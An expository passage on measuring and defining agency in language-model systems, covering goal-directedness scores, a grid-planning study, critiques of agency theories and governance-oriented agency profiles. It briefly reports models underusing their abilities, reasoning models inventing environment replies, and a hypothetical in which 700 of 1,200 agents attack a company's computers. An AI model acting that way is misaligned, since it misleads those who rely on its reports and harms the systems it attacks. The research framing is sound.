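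The adaptation lasts only as long as the text that records it. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. If the harness deletes the agent's notes, the agent will trust the faulty tool again the next day. A tester should therefore report both whether an adaptation occurs and how long it lasts.

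Dung recommends a related test from animal psychology, in which researchers remove the value of a reward that an animal has learned to work for. An animal acting out of habit keeps working for the reward, while one that considers outcomes stops. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door that made a key useful, GPT-OSS-20B usually ignored the key but sometimes still fetched it, which looks like a mixture of habitual and outcome-based control.

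### How much of its ability does a model use?

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* compares a model's results with the best that its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score).

Suppose there are three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high, and the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 16 centimetres. The tallest possible tower is 18, but the model might measure blocks only well enough to average 17.6. If it actually averages 17, its goal-directedness is (17 − 16)/(17.6 − 16), or about 0.63. If it averaged 17.6, it would score 1, even though some of its towers would be shorter than 18.

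To estimate full ability, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately and then simulated 10,000 attempts by a model that used all its skills fully. They gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic four tasks:

- find the two tallest blocks by taking unreliable measurements, and stack them;
- divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible;
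- plan two such towers and also build them, despite random errors and distractions;
- do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Each model made 30 attempts at every task with three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. Both seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, which lowered their scores.

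The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent, and the models had information that they could repeat a measurement to improve the estimate. Averaging four readings halves the error. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, generated text saying that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, although no block was taller than 10 centimetres.

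Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the measuring task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, it performed well below its estimated ability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. A low score may not reflect a lack of commitment to the goal, however. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block only once may be pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs that took too long, usually more than about 100 steps, which could have inflated the scores of models that lost track of the task. They could not evaluate reasoning models systematically, because these often invented the environment's replies. They ran the experiments in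 March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the latest systems.

A thermostat that always kept the room as close to its setting as its heater allowed would score 1. The measure is useful for comparing systems that we already describe as having goals, but not for deciding which systems to describe that way.

Arghal and colleagues' main experiment with GPT-OSS-20B covered 300 grids and 3,000 runs. The model's accuracy fell steadily as the goal got farther away, up to about 20 steps. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, its internal activity contained more information about the grid's layout and about moves several steps ahead. Afterwards, it was more specific to the next move. A tester who looked only at the later stage could therefore conclude that the model never plans ahead.

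These results come from grids the model could see in full. Arghal and colleagues chose such grids partly because language-model agents, including the leading ones, did badly when they could see only part of the grid, and often revisited the same squares. The experiment therefore did not require the model to remember what was out of sight, as most real tasks do.

### A company's claim to have found agency

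Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) claim in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* that current AI systems have achieved agency but not intelligence. Three of the five authors work for a company, Semarx Research, and the paper proposes a monitoring system based on its own measure, so the claim needs independent support.

They describe a system by its present state *S*, its action *A* and the next state *S*′. It has agency if the state does not fully determine the action ("choice"), if the action affects the next state ("effect"), and if the quantity

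Δ*H* = *H*(*S*′ | *S*, *A*) − *H*(*S*, *A* | *S*′)

is not zero ("asymmetry"). Here *H* is entropy, so Δ*H* compares how hard it is to predict the outcome from the state and action with how hard it is to work backwards from the outcome.

The conditions are very easy to meet. For example, a lamp that an electronic coin toss turns on or off at random every minute counts as an agent. The lamp's present state does not determine the next toss, which gives 1 bit of choice. The toss has an effect because it completely determines whether the lamp is on next. Knowing the lamp's next state reveals the toss but not the lamp's earlier state, so Δ*H* is 0 − 1 = −1. Whenever the states before and after the action are equally varied, Δ*H* is minus the amount of choice, so the third condition adds nothing to the first.

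Hafez and colleagues also calculate *bi-predictability*, which is the information that the state and action share with the outcome, divided by the total entropy of all three. For the lamp this is 1/3. They report an average of 0.33 for trained programs that control a simulated running robot, and present this value as typical of agency.

To test language models, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B converse with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a total of 4,574 turns. They treated Llama's replies as actions and the other model's next message as the outcome. They counted Llama as making choices because software picked its tokens partly at random. Without this randomness, Llama would not be an agent by their definition, even if its answers improved. Their measure did detect the contradictions, changes of subject and irrelevant remarks they inserted, so it may help identify conversations that have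 gone wrong.

### Can a system own a goal that people gave it?

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the 2009 conditions that Barandiaran helped to formulate, and conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. They accept that a harness brings a model closer to being the source of its own activity, because the model can rewrite the text it will respond to next. But the model does not produce or maintain itself, and it loses nothing if it fails to repair a program. Its developers also choose the standard used to judge it in training.

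They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a kind of library that can talk. On their account, its answers have the structure of purposeful behaviour because it learned from texts by people who had purposes. They acknowledge that philosophers who define the mind by how it processes information could call it an agent. The dispute is therefore mostly about what agency requires, so better performance by language models would not resolve it.

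But employees also pursue goals that other people give them. An accountant who prepares a stranger's tax return because her employer told her to is still an agent. Dung holds that a definition of agency should not depend on whether a system evolved or was designed. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, likewise asks only whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. If the best explanation of a system's edits is that it is trying to repair the program, then by this test it doesn't matter who asked for the repair.

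A defender of Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that the accountant accepts the task because of other goals, such as earning a living. She can also refuse it or resign. A language-model agent seems more like a thermostat, which maintains a new temperature setting just as it did the old one.

That comparison is too simple, because developers also train models to be honest and harmless, so a model may refuse a user's request. The model got these standards from its developers, but the accountant also got many of hers from other people, her parents and teachers, so the origin of their goals doesn't distinguish the two cases.

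Asking whether a system can reconsider a goal is more useful than asking where the goal came from. Dung's most demanding kind of agency requires a system to have beliefs, to recognise its reasons as reasons, and to endorse or reject them after reflection. A tester could give a system good grounds for abandoning its task and see whether it stops, then check that equally forceful but irrelevant remarks don't make it stop. Passing this test would distinguish the system from a thermostat, which the origin of its goal doesn't do, though it would not satisfy someone who thinks an agent must have its own survival at stake.

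Butlin sets a lower bar for acting on reasons. According to Dung, Butlin argues that some reinforcement-learning systems meet it because they represent what each action would lead to and how valuable the result would be, and choose accordingly. Dung replies that this is goal-directed control, and that reasons in the full sense have to belong to the system. Language-model agents complicate the question because they can state their reasons. An agent may write that a test failed because a variable was empty, then give the variable a value. To find out whether the stated reason guided the edit, a tester would have to change the reason and see whether the edit changed too.

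Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object that language-model agents do not reliably sustain coherent goals, because they inherit problems such as unpredictability from the models they run on. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better at keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour directed to a single purpose. The evidence from GPT-OSS-20B is mixed. Rotating the grid did not affect its behaviour, but a useless key distracted it.

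### The model, the instance or the group

When many copies of a model run at once, they share parameters, but each copy, or *instance*, has its own text and may have its own task. A goal that someone gives to one instance affects the others only if they receive it in a message.

If 1,200 agents exchange messages during a security test and 700 of them attack a company's computers, is the attacker one agent or 700?

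Treating the underlying model as the agent explains little. If all the instances have the same parameters, those parameters can't explain why 700 of them take part and 500 do not. The difference must come from their instructions, the messages they receive, or chance. It is usually best to start by treating each instance as an agent, because we can then ask what it has read and what it is trying to do.

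Whether the group is also an agent depends on how its members affect one another. If each of the 1,200 had a 58 per cent chance of joining, independently of the others, the number joining would typically vary by only about 17 across repetitions. Much larger swings would suggest that the agents influenced one another. That influence may not be enough to make the group an agent, since investors also influence one another in a stock-market panic and few people would call the market an agent.

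Disturbing the group would give stronger evidence. If a tester removed the agents responsible for one part of a shared task and others took over that part, the group would be keeping a goal despite a change of members. If the work stopped, the group would be better described as many agents with similar goals. A tester can't tell which description fits by counting the participants.

Noema's *Why AI Doesn't Need A 'Mind' To Matter* (2026) discusses Moltbook, a social network where AI agents exchange messages while people watch. It recalls the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's remark that spectators at a cricket match see the players and their actions but no separate thing called team spirit. A group's goal could likewise be a pattern in what its members do and still be real, but the pattern would have to predict something that the members' separate goals do not. Agents that merely reply to one another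 on a network don't meet that condition.

### Profiles instead of a verdict

People who regulate AI systems often need to know what a system can do without supervision, whether or not it counts as an agent. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) therefore treats agency as a matter of degree. In this paper, a system is more agentic if people specify less of how it should reach its goal, and if it affects the world more directly, is more goal-directed and plans further ahead. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and the generality of their abilities, and uses the grades to draw up "agentic profiles".

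Dung's profile has five dimensions. Goal-directedness is the basic one, and a system without any is not an agent. Autonomy is the ability to start and continue acting without intervention, and it increases with learning. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a person's help. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, and intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Verdicts marked "stated" in the table are Dung's own, and the rest apply his criteria.

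| Dimension | Bare model | Chat assistant | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal (stated) | Minimal | At least minimal |
| Autonomy | None (stated) | None: it waits for a prompt (stated) | Low: it needs a task, then continues alone |
| Efficacy | None (stated) | None (stated) | Depends on its tools and on who approves its actions |
| Planning | None if it learned only to predict text | Limited if it remembers nothing between conversations (stated) | Depends on its training and memory |
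| Intentionality | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unsettled |

On this account, one system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A coding agent therefore ranks above the bare model inside it. The coding agent can't be ranked against a bacterium, which scores higher on starting its own activity but doesn't plan.

A profile also shows which design choices matter. A coding agent has no efficacy in Dung's sense if a person has to carry out every command it suggests, but it has some if it runs the commands itself while the person watches and can step in. The model may be identical in both cases, so a rule that applied only to models would not distinguish them.

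The grades still depend on the definition of each scale. Dung gives a video-game program low efficacy because it acts only in a virtual environment, and reserves high efficacy for systems that act directly on the physical world. By that standard, a software agent that can empty a bank account might score lower than a robot that can stack boxes. For governance, it would make more sense to grade efficacy by how large the effects are and how easily they can be reversed.
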